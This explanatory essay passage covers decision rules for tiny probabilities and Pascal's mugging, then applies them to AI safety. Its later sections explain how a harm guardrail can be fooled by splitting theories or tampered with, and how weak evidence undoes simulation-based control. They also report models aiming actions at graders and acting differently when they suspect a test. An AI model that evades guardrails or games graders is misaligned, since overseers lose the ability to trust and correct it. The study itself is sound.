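In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney proposes a less demanding general standard for choice, stochastic dominance. An agent must not choose a dominated option, but it may choose either option when neither dominates. Considered in isolation, saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving a vast number do not dominate each other, so this standard allows both.

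But agents make real choices while uncertain about value those choices don't affect, and the Indus Valley example showed that this uncertainty can make the risky option dominant. The formula there requires the scale of the spread to be at least v ÷ ε, the sure gain divided by the probability of the prize, when the uncertainty follows a bell-like curve with exponential tails. If the sure gain is one life and the probability is one in a million, an uncertainty of about a million lives is enough, provided that the prize is large enough. At one in a billion, the uncertainty must be about a billion lives, and at one in 10³⁰, about 10³⁰ lives. So with a given amount of background uncertainty, an agent must follow expected value at moderate odds but may refuse the gamble at extreme ones.

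The odds at which long shots stop being dominant depend on astronomy as well as philosophy. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that the total value in the universe probably depends on how many inhabited planets there are, and that reasonable uncertainty about their number makes many long shots dominant at odds of one in a billion and probably at much longer odds. Wilkinson adds that giving even a little credence to a much wider spread might make long shots dominant at still longer odds, in which case the theory would offer little protection from fanatical choices.

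The formula suggests limits to that extension. The background must be widely spread at every level of value, not only in the tails. If an agent is 99% sure that the background lies within a ten-life range, some one-life interval in that range has at least 9.9% of the probability. At odds of one in a billion, the second term of the formula is then far larger than the first, whatever the agent believes about the remaining 1%. The background must also have no worst possible value. If it has one, the safe option is certain to exceed it and the risky option is not, so the risky option is less likely to reach values just above it.

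### The beliefs that decide

A fanatic's choices depend mainly on the probability of the largest prize. If the estimate rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁹, an expected-value maximiser will sacrifice ten times as much for the same prize. If the prize is infinite, the sacrifice is no longer proportional to the probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff and, under a further plausible assumption, must take whichever option makes the infinite payoff more likely, however slightly. They imagine a civilisation that can either build a lasting utopia or keep researching ways to achieve infinite value. If its people are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as they grow more confident that it will fail, unless they become completely certain that success is impossible.

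An agent with bounded utility is protected from trading toward ever longer odds, but it needs to know how far the world's value is from the upper bound. Evidence about ancient history or distant galaxies can therefore change its choices even when it doesn't change what those choices will achieve. An agent that gives up transitivity has to consider which trades it will be offered later, because a series of individually good trades can leave it with a gamble it likes less than the one it started with.

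On Tarsney's view, whether an agent must take a gamble at long odds depends on how uncertain it is about value it cannot affect. Learning more about the rest of the universe can make a required gamble optional, even if the probability and size of the prize stay the same.

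## Rules that ignore very small probabilities

Probability discounting treats every probability below a threshold as zero. Unlike a ceiling on utility, it doesn't limit how much a prize can be worth. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal could keep his wallet whatever the mugger promised if he set his threshold above the probability that the mugger would deliver.

In the early eighteenth century, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed solving the St Petersburg gamble by ignoring cases with a very small probability, which he wrote "must be neglected and counted for nulls". *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes the thresholds that later writers chose. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Bradley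 Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the odds of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. He thinks people may reasonably set different thresholds.

The threshold determines what a St Petersburg ticket is worth to an agent, because each toss the agent counts adds $1 to the ticket's expected value. The ticket is worth about $13 under Buffon's threshold, which excludes every toss after the 13th, and about $50 under Monton's, which excludes every toss after the 50th.

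Monton argues that a rational agent must ignore probabilities below its threshold, while Nicholas Smith (2014) argues only that it is allowed to. Smith also lets the threshold vary between situations, and his rule might not apply at all to gambles with finitely many outcomes. It may therefore solve the St Petersburg problem without protecting the agent from a mugger, whose offer has only a few outcomes.

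Even a strict threshold still allows some objectionable gambles. If an agent with unbounded utility uses Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it will give up any sure benefit for a large enough prize whose probability is just above that threshold. Few people would find this much more sensible than doing so when the probability is just below it. Monton's defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, which makes the boundary less arbitrary, but the agent still accepts some absurdly long odds.

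### Splitting one risk into many

The simplest version of the rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, deletes every outcome with a probability below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Which outcomes the agent deletes then depends on how finely it divides them. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding. The agent takes that risk into account. But if an engineer lists the same risk as 100 valves, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the explosion, the agent ignores all of it because every item is below the threshold.

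The natural fix is to count two outcomes as the same if the agent is indifferent between them. The 100 explosions then count as one outcome, but they become different outcomes again if each valve would cause slightly different damage. In the extreme case, someone throws a dart at a board where every point has a different prize. The chance of hitting any particular point may be zero, so the agent would have to ignore every possible result of the throw.

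Naive discounting also makes an agent indifferent to a free lottery ticket if the chance of winning is below the threshold. Kosonen's second version, lexical discounting, uses the ignored outcomes to break ties, so the agent takes the ticket. But the rescaling can still lead it to choose a plainly worse option. Suppose the threshold is 3% and a machine draws a random number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $10 for numbers 1 to 50 and $100 for number 51. Option B is the same, except that it pays $100 for number 50 as well. B is therefore better for number 50 and equal to A for every other number. After the agent deletes the $100 prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities, however, A is worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10 = $5.00. The agent therefore chooses A.

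An agent can avoid this mistake by ignoring unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. It then disregards numbers 50 and 51 for both options, finds a tie, and picks B as the tiebreaker. This repair brings back the splitting problem in a new form. With a threshold of 2%, consider three further options:

| Number drawn | Option D | Option E | Option F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
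| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the agent compares D with E, each option pays the same on number 1 as on number 2, so the two numbers form a single state with a probability of 2%. The agent counts this state and prefers D, which is worth $20 on average. When it compares E with F, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so the agent ignores it and prefers E. When it compares F with D, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states at 1% each. The agent ignores both and prefers F, which pays $1 on the remaining numbers, where D pays nothing. Its preferences are therefore circular. The agent could avoid this by dividing up the states once for all three options, but then adding F as an option would change its choice between D and E.

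Kosonen's more successful versions use cumulative probabilities. In stochastic discounting, the agent finds the largest amount for which its chance of gaining at least that much is not below the threshold, and treats any larger gain as if it were that amount. It treats losses in the same way. Tail discounting instead removes some probability from both the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. Both versions handle the earlier options correctly. A and B each give a 51% chance of at least $10, so they tie and the agent picks B.

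Stochastic discounting also solves the problem with the valves. Even if each valve would cause a different amount of damage, the chance of an explosion at least as bad as the smallest is still 1 in 100,000. The agent merely treats the nine larger explosions as if they were no worse than the smallest.

Whether the agent resists the mugger depends on whether it evaluates its final situation or its gains and losses from a baseline. If it evaluates its final situation and thinks it has a reasonable chance of going to heaven, then an outcome as good as a quadrillion happy days is not unlikely, and it will take the mugger's offer seriously. Measuring from a baseline avoids this, but Kosonen notes that an agent that ignores the background in this way must sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

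### Small risks taken many times

For a penny, an agent with a threshold of one in a million would accept a 5 in 10 million chance of killing everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 4,000 deaths. If it accepts the same bargain two million times, it earns $20,000, and the chance that it kills everyone is

1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)^2,000,000 ≈ 63%

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that it is irrational to neglect very small probabilities. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, credits him with the point that agents who neglect them will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson make a related argument that, over the long run, someone who consistently ignores small risks of catastrophe may make one nearly inevitable.

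Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This works well when the agent knows a series is coming. Any three of the penny bargains carry a combined risk of 1.5 in a million, which is above the threshold, so the agent refuses them all. But it still accepts a single bargain if it expects never to be offered another, and its answer depends on which choices it regards as similar.

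The reply is harder to apply when different agents make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If there are two million systems and each has a 1 in 2 million chance, firing them all will probably save the planet. But if each operator ignores its own chance, none of them fires. The operators could consider what they can achieve as a group, but then whether one of them should fire depends on how many others exist, even if the others are too far away to influence, and an operator with the only system should not fire.

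A similar problem arises when one act puts many people at risk. Suppose someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air, and everyone in the crowd finds it exciting. Each person has a negligible chance of being hit, so under the discounting rule the shot is good for each of them. But in a crowd of 1.5 million, with a 5 in 10 million risk for each person, there is a 75% chance that the bullet hits someone. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must give up the principle that an act is better overall if it gives each person better prospects. This is a serious drawback, but a defender of discounting can accept it and judge the shot by the chance that it hurts anybody.

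### Small changes to middling odds

Tail discounting affects only the ends of the range of outcomes. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that a tiny change in probability can still decide a choice when it falls in the middle. Suppose a wonderful future worth 10¹² units already has a 50% chance of coming about. An agent can either secure 1 extra unit whatever happens or raise that chance by one in 100 billion. The increase is worth 10⁻¹¹ × 10¹² = 10 units, so an expected-value maximiser chooses it. So does an agent that cuts 1% from each tail, because the cuts don't reach the change. Tarsney thinks that nearly every practical case is of this kind. A candidate always has some chance of winning without one particular vote, and humanity could either survive or perish without one more donation.

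The agent could focus on the difference its own action makes. A single vote will almost certainly change nothing, so an agent that ignores unlikely states can ignore the chance that its vote decides the election. Tarsney describes a more careful rule, quantile discounting, that has the same effect. The agent orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the options position by position. If one option is better over nearly the whole range, the agent chooses it, however much worse it is in the rest.

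This rule resists every small shift in probability, but it leads to another case of circular preferences. Suppose the agent ignores differences that cover no more than a thousandth of the probability range. It starts with 1,001 years of life in each of 1,000 equally likely states. Someone offers to add a year in 999 of the states and take away 1,000 years in the other one. The agent accepts, and it keeps accepting as the offer is repeated with the loss in a new state each time. After 1,000 trades, each state has lost 1,000 years once and gained a year 999 times. The agent now has exactly 1,000 years for certain, one fewer than it started with.

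As Tarsney summarises Pietro Cibinel's dilemma, discounting can avoid fanaticism only if the agent's preferences run in a circle. One reply is that the circle can be extremely long. If the agent ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, completing the circle takes at least 10¹⁵ trades. Tarsney suggests that an agent may have no fixed preference between a sure gain and a tiny shift in probability. It can then choose the sure gain each time and treat its past choices as binding. In the example, it would accept 999 trades and refuse the last, because its earlier choices commit it to ranking its current position at least as high as the original 1,001 years.

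### Paying for a bet that was free

Kosonen thinks the most serious objection is a money pump. Suppose the threshold is 2%. The agent holds a ticket that gives it $1 with 98% probability. In the other 2% of cases, it must take a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1 million. Before the coin lands, someone will offer to cancel the toss and let the agent leave with nothing.

At the start, the million-dollar loss has a probability of only 1%, so the agent ignores it and values the ticket's 99% chance of $1 at 99 cents. If it reaches the toss, the chance of losing becomes 50%, and it will choose to cancel. The agent can foresee that cancelling would leave it with only a 98% chance of $1, which is worth a cent less, so it will pay half a cent now to make cancelling impossible. It therefore pays to keep a 1% risk of losing a million dollars, and it would do the same if the loss were a trillion.

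The agent could avoid the payment through resolute choice, the policy of adopting a plan and sticking to it. Here the plan would be to refuse the cancellation. Kosonen finds this untenable because the agent must then knowingly accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could leave with nothing. With a slightly different ticket, the planned toss would lead almost certainly to ruin. An agent that never thinks about its later choices would escape this money pump but lose money when the same trades come in a different order.

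Two replies seem better. The first applies to the versions that measure gains and losses from a baseline. An agent that treats its current ticket as the baseline sees the cancellation as removing a loss, so it does not pay to prevent it, but it is still vulnerable if it does not yet have the ticket. The second is that an expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility has a similar weakness, as Lin's trades with St Petersburg tickets showed. However, those trades require a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs, while a coin and a 2% chance are enough to exploit the discounter.

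### One estimate near the line

A threshold makes some beliefs harmless and others critical. If the threshold is one in a million and the agent puts the mugger's honesty at 10⁻²⁰, its estimate can rise a trillionfold without changing what it does. The mugger also gains nothing by naming a bigger number. To reach the threshold, he would have to supply evidence that multiplied the estimate by 10¹⁴.

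Near the threshold, however, a small change in the estimate can greatly change what the agent does. If the threshold is one in a million and a risk would cause a loss of 10 million units, the agent will give up as much as 11 units to prevent it at an estimate of 1.1 in a million, but nothing at 0.9 in a million. An expected-utility maximiser would still give up as much as 9 units at the lower estimate. The agent would need records of around 100 million similar cases to distinguish the two probabilities empirically.

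Someone who wants the agent to run the risk therefore needs only weak evidence. Evidence that is 1.22 times as likely if the danger is absent as if it is present would lower the estimate from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million, and one slightly reassuring report might be enough. If the agent uses naive discounting, the manipulator can succeed without changing the agent's beliefs, by giving it a list of separate valves. Equally weak evidence in the other direction would make the agent suddenly take a distraction seriously.

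Even with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a misjudged probability could lose Bostrom's Pascal his wallet. His estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ is only five times smaller than the threshold. If a tenfold error had led him to 10⁻¹⁵ instead, he would have been above the threshold and would have handed over the wallet for a large enough promise.

Kosonen describes how a trader could profit from the jump. The agent holds a ticket whose chance of winning the 10-million-unit prize is just below one in a million, so it considers the ticket worthless. The trader offers to raise the chance to exactly one in a million, which would make the ticket worth 10 units to the agent. The agent will pay almost 10 units for this, however tiny the increase. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the earlier pump, since the agent at least gets something for its money.

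A designer can make the jump less abrupt by also reducing probabilities just above the threshold. Suppose the agent's weight for a probability rises steadily from zero at one in a million to its full value at two in a million. Mistaking a probability of 0.9 in a million for 1.1 in a million then changes what the agent will spend by 2 units instead of 11. However, a manipulator who can multiply the stakes by five or six can still cause a change of about 11 units.

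### Ignoring what is far-fetched

Kaczmarek thinks no probability threshold captures what is wrong with the mugger's offer. He contrasts two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for his pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even if the two offers had the same expected value, because snow in Los Angeles is extremely unlikely but requires nothing strange to happen, whereas magic would overturn his whole understanding of the world.

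His first principle allows an agent to ignore any possibility that is far enough from the actual world. A possibility's distance is how much the agent would have to change its best model of the world if that possibility were real. Ten heads in a row is improbable but close, because coins often land heads. Invisible goblins that pull objects to the ground are far away because the laws of nature would be different, even though rockets and bees would behave just as they do now.

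People are often unsure which model is right, so Kaczmarek tried averaging the distances. Suppose an agent is considering three possible events and has three models of the world:

| Model | Credence | Distance of event 1 | Distance of event 2 | Distance of event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Second | 0.49 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Third | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The average distance of event 1 is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 200 = 102.49, and event 3 has the same average. The average for event 2 is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1 = 98.02. If the agent may ignore any event with an average distance above 100, it may ignore events 1 and 3 and treat event 2 as certain, even though event 2 is close only in a model that the agent considers 2% likely.

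Averaging distances also fails for a device that would destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is true. Suppose the agent considers the two theories equally likely, and the disaster has a distance of 1 under the first theory and 100 under the second. The average is 50.5, which might be large enough for the agent to ignore the disaster, even though nobody should switch on the device.

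Kaczmarek therefore revised the principle. An agent may ignore an event only if it happens solely in models that the agent hardly believes, and the agent gives those models very little credence even in total. The agent must now consider the device and the three events, as well as the snow, but it may ignore the mugger's magic.

This principle handles several of the earlier objections well. A valve failure, a falling bullet and a long series of small accidents are all possible in ordinary models of the world, so the agent keeps counting them no matter how it divides them up or how often it faces them. But the principle still depends on probability, in the form of the agent's credence in models. If the agent sets its threshold at a total credence of one in a million, an error near that threshold again determines whether it counts a possibility. A manipulator would need to make a strange theory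 slightly more credible, which may be harder than changing one forecast. Kaczmarek also admits that a warlord who makes an ordinary-sounding offer may be lying. His principle rules out her offer only if the reward is so large that no one could deliver it without magic.

A further difficulty is that Kaczmarek permits the agent to ignore outlandish events but does not require it to. Given two equally unlikely outlandish offers, one with twice the reward of the other, the agent could ignore the better offer, count the worse one, and so choose the worse one. Requiring the agent to ignore both would remove the problem, but Kaczmarek prefers to let people take a chance on outlandish events.

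Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* proposes a similar test based on what is normal. Kaczmarek reads Smith as also allowing an agent to ignore the snow in Moonshot, but suspects that his own account copes better with uncertainty about what counts as normal.

Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent knows will not happen. Kosonen argues that this leads to a money pump too. Suppose someone knows that they won't guess all seven numbers in a lottery but doesn't know that they won't guess five. They hold a ticket that pays a modest prize for five. If it wins, they can swap it for a ticket that pays a fortune for all seven. Once they learn that they guessed five, they will no longer know that they didn't guess all seven, so they will accept the swap. But today they know that the second ticket would lose, so they would pay to prevent the swap.

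### Two cut-offs for AI systems

In the engineering preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan applies Nicholas Smith's rule to AI agents and ties the threshold to the agent's own reliability. The agent estimates the probability that its reasoning or perception has failed, for example through a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception, and ignores every hypothesis less likely than that. Razdan argues that if a stranger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹² and a malfunction 10⁻¹⁰, evidence for the story will always be better evidence of a malfunction. Razdan also recommends bounding the agent's utility where possible and having the agent keep a running estimate of how often people make malicious offers.

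This is less arbitrary than a 56-year-old's risk of death, but the argument skips a step. Evidence favours a malfunction only if a malfunction would have produced that same evidence. Suppose the stranger correctly predicts a random ten-digit number, and a faulty agent would have seen a match only by luck, with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The evidence then favours the stranger's story by 100 million to one. Razdan must assume that the fault itself could fake the match, and the probability of such a specific fault may be far below 10⁻¹⁰.

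The threshold also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. People deceive AI systems much more often than 1 time in 10 billion. If an agent estimated its chance of being deceived at 1 in 1,000, it would ignore a 1 in 100,000 risk of a nuclear meltdown. Razdan replies to a similar worry that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than realistic failure rates, and that specialists can analyse the rest separately with other thresholds. But an attacker could persuade the agent that its sensors are unreliable, which would make it raise its threshold and ignore risks it had previously guarded against.

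Razdan suggests that a committee of agents could safely use a lower threshold, because a majority of them would rarely fail together. If three independent agents each fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. But copies of one program are not independent, since the same bug or false message can make them all fail.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a cut-off differently. They propose a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail counts small risks of harm in full but limits the influence of implausible theories. It multiplies each theory's plausibility, given the data, by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. The theory with the highest product is the cautious one, and the guardrail uses that theory's prediction as its estimate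 of the risk.

Suppose the system blocks any action with an estimated risk above 2%, and it is considering four theories:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | about 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Slightly risky | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Dangerous | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Outlandish | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Averaged over all the theories, the risk is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The system instead uses the dangerous theory, which has the highest product, so it estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the action. The outlandish theory has no effect on the result. Nobody can override the guardrail by describing a bigger catastrophe, because it counts only whether harm happens, not how large the harm is.

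Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from an unchanging source, the estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The cautious theory is the one with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, so its product is at least as high as the true theory's. Once the data have made the true theory the most plausible, the cautious theory can match its product only by predicting at least as much harm. The proof assumes the system gave the true theory some probability from the start. When the data are not independent, the bounds hold only with some probability, and bounds that hold with higher probability are usually looser.

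Until there is enough data to identify the true theory, the guardrail can fail. If the outlandish theory in the table is true, harm is certain, but the system estimates the risk at 50%, though it would still block the action. Splitting a theory into variants can cause a worse failure. Suppose the dangerous theory is replaced by 100 slightly different variants, each with a plausibility of 0.0001. Each variant's product is only 0.00005, so the slightly risky theory now has the highest product, and the estimate drops from 50% to 1%. The system then allows the action, although it considers danger exactly as likely as before.

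Bengio and colleagues also warn that an agent might tamper with the guardrail. It could look for unusual situations in which harm occurs but the system records none.

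## An AI that may think it is in a simulation or a test

An AI can be unsure whether it is running in a simulation or whether its task is a test. Some writers have proposed keeping an AI well behaved by making it take these possibilities seriously. Others worry that outsiders could use the same uncertainty to steer it.

### Anthropic capture

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described "anthropic capture", in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to act in ways the simulators would reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists it as a way to control what an AI can do, along with sealing the AI in a box and setting tripwires that shut it down. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 online forum post by Rolf Nelson. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests leaving texts,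 called "AI Easter eggs", for a future AI to find, which might lead it to suspect that it is in a simulation testing its benevolence.

In Armstrong's miracle design, the AI has no stake in the ordinary world, so the probability of the miracle cancels. An AI under anthropic capture has something to gain in the real world and something to lose in a simulation, so the probability of a simulation has to be high enough. Call it q. Suppose misconduct gains the AI G units if its world is real and costs it D units if simulators are watching, while good conduct is worth nothing either way. Misconduct is then worth

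(1 − q) × G − q × D

and the AI behaves if q is above G ÷ (G + D). If G is 10 and D is 90, the threshold is 10%. An AI that puts q at 20% values misconduct at 8 − 18 = −10 units, so it behaves.

Weak evidence is enough to undo this. At a probability of 20%, the odds of a simulation are 1 to 4, and at the 10% threshold they are 1 to 9. An observation that is 2.25 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation therefore brings the AI to the threshold, and anything stronger makes it misbehave. The AI could find such evidence itself, for instance by noticing physical detail that a simulator would be unlikely to compute, or somebody could fabricate it.

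The AI also has to believe that the simulators would punish misconduct. If it thinks only one in four would, and that the rest wouldn't react, the expected penalty drops to 22.5 units and the threshold rises to about 31%. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks why the imagined simulators would favour AIs that treat people well, and doubts that any such idea is plausible enough to make a superintelligence spare humanity.

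Believing that a second simulator might reward misconduct has the same effect on the AI as evidence against the first simulator. Suppose the AI still assigns a 20% probability to the punishing simulator but now assigns 5% to a rewarding one, leaving 75% for the real world. Misconduct is then worth 7.5 − 18 units plus 5% of the promised reward, so the AI misbehaves if the reward is above 210 units. If the probability of the rewarding simulator is only one in a million, the reward has to exceed about 10 million units.

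A designer might try to make the scheme safer by suggesting a harsher penalty, such as 10 billion units, so that the AI behaves as long as q is above about one in a billion. But an AI that takes penalties of that size seriously should also take equally large rewards seriously. If its utility has no upper limit, it is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging by anyone who can pose as a simulator.

The real-world gain may also be far larger than 10. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with something can expect a simulator to switch it off long before it succeeds, so nearly all its possible gain depends on its world being real. With G at 1,000 and D still at 90, it misbehaves unless it is about 92% sure it is in a simulation. Supporters of these schemes reply that simulated AIs could greatly outnumber real ones, and that a young AI could not tell which it was. This works only while the simulators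 know at least as much as the AI does about what a real universe looks like.

### Paying distant AIs with influence

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed a last resort for designers who can't work out how to program human values into an AI. The AI would defer to superintelligences that other civilisations may have built elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours. In early versions of the proposal, the AI would copy whatever it believed those superintelligences were building, or follow the instructions it predicted they would send if asked.

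His newer version relies on acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act accordingly. The designers give their AI the goal of having a "cookie" exist in many distant regions. A cookie is something like a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't put cookies in those regions, but a superintelligence there can, using very few of its resources. In return, the AI lets that superintelligence influence what it does here. Bostrom calls such a value porous because it spreads over a large volume and leaves most of the room for other things.

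The designers can add the porous value to whatever other goal they manage to install. If U₁ is the AI's utility from that goal and is not negative, its total utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂) + ε × U₂

where U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie, γ is the weight on the porous value, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even if U₁ is zero.

Suppose the main goal has gone wrong and the AI wants only paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. Persuading another 1% of alien AIs to build a cookie raises its utility by 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in a thousand, so it will give up as many as 10⁸ galaxies for that. (Bostrom puts the figure at 10⁹, which is ten times what his formula supports.) Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have 1% of the influence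 within that group. With 10⁸ galaxies, that would still leave people a hundred.

The AI makes concessions here because it believes they lead to cookies elsewhere. If it gives this only a one-in-a-billion chance, it will give up a tenth of a galaxy, and people's share falls to a ten-millionth of a galaxy, or about 10,000 stars. The loss is proportional to the fall in the estimate, without the sudden reversal that occurs at the threshold in anthropic capture. People need little compared with what the AI controls, so the scheme works despite large errors in the estimate, as long as the AI doesn't round it down to zero.

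A careless definition of U₂ would remove this tolerance. Bostrom considers counting the fraction of Hubble volumes, regions about the size of the observable universe, that contain a cookie. If only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, no trade could raise U₂ by more than 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the porous value would have practically no effect. Counting the fraction of superintelligences instead avoids this problem but rewards an alien AI for making copies of itself to gain influence. Counting only superintelligences that arose independently removes that reward but creates a reason to stop rivals from arising. Bostrom notes that this can distort the behaviour of an AI that can't stop rivals, if it gives some probability to being able to.

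Other civilisations could also unintentionally weaken the AI's reason to trade. If many AIs want cookies, alien superintelligences may build every plausible kind anyway, and our AI could benefit from them without giving anything in return. Bostrom suggests an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its builder made it to trade with this AI.

Bostrom also warns against encouraging trade by having the AI value early events more than late ones. With a discount rate of 1% a year that extends into the past, a cookie made 13.8 billion years ago would count for about 10^60,000,000 times as much as one made today. The AI would then focus on extremely improbable hypotheses, such as that it is in a simulation and really exists at a far earlier time. To avoid this, Bostrom proposes a discount that levels off.

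### Simulators inside the prior

The AI in Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging uses Solomonoff induction, which treats hypotheses as computer programs and favours shorter ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of those programs could take control of the AI's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument: many programs contain agents with preferences, and those agents will try to influence the prior and will be able to do so effectively.

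Suppose the AI has to predict the next reading from a camera. One program simulates our universe and reads off what the camera sees. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants discover how simple their laws are and guess that somebody elsewhere may be simulating universes like theirs to make predictions. They work out what data that person is probably looking at and reproduce it in places where a program might read it. Their program then predicts the camera's readings perfectly until an important decision comes up, when they send a false reading that suits them.

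If the honest program is 500 bits long and the inhabited one is 480, the inhabited one starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. The camera's past readings cannot change that ratio, because both programs predict them equally well. If the lengths were swapped, the honest program would have the same advantage. So whether the AI trusts its camera depends on a small relative difference between two lengths that nobody knows how to measure.

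*response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants could not aim their message, because they live in the program's working memory and can't see which events the program sends to its output. In the post's example, there are 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, which makes about 10³⁸ combinations, and the inhabitants could only guess among them, however intelligent they were. Christiano answers in the discussion below the post that the honest program faces the same difficulty, since hardly any output rule would pick out one particular camera on Earth. He adds that the inhabitants can ignore rules that produce nonsense and try for many of the others at once, perhaps by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras. Even if the probability that they try is just 1%, their program loses only about seven bits'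 worth of weight. He grants that the real camera appears earlier in history and has less going on around it, but he considers both advantages small.

The post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* withdraws an earlier rejection of the whole argument, which was based on the claim that if a good prior takes simulators seriously, then so should we. The post explains that this was wrong because Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, it is a strange coincidence that its data come from a robot's sensors and not from the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about influencing decision-makers would explain the coincidence, so the simulation hypothesis gains weight that a reasoner who knew it was a machine would not give it.

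The author still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and provide a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care very much about other universes. Every important decision that passes without interference is also evidence against them. Wei Dai had already answered this last point, arguing that simulators could abandon each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from the untouched history, so that their total weight would not fall.

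No real machine can run Solomonoff induction, because it needs unlimited computation. One commenter proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another answered that the time limit would probably exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes enormous computation, and that the search might instead find a shorter predictor with goals of its own. A third suggested that the AI could refuse on principle to act on what such simulators want, which would leave them no reason to interfere. But the AI needs beliefs before it can apply a principle, and a belief the simulators planted would look to it like any other fact.

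### When "this is a test" is a good guess

For today's language models, "this is a test" is often a likely hypothesis. Developers score a model's answers during training, and evaluators put it through artificial scenarios before and after release. Experiments with these models therefore measure how easily beliefs about being watched change and whether behavior changes with them, but they provide little evidence about how an AI would respond to odds of one in a billion.

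The evaluation organisation METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach according to the kind of test it thought it was in. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its training. On tasks designed to bring out such behaviour, the models reasoned openly about the grader, the automatic process that scores their work, in 30–32% of transcripts. They aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted on a belief they had not stated.

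Researchers can also look for such beliefs inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence that the belief affected its behaviour than what the model says.

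Telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable way to change the model's beliefs, because the model may take the statement as part of a test. Højmark and colleagues had this problem when they put a grader's preferences in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. An evaluator who saw only the results would have concluded that both models cared about users.

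### Implanting beliefs through training

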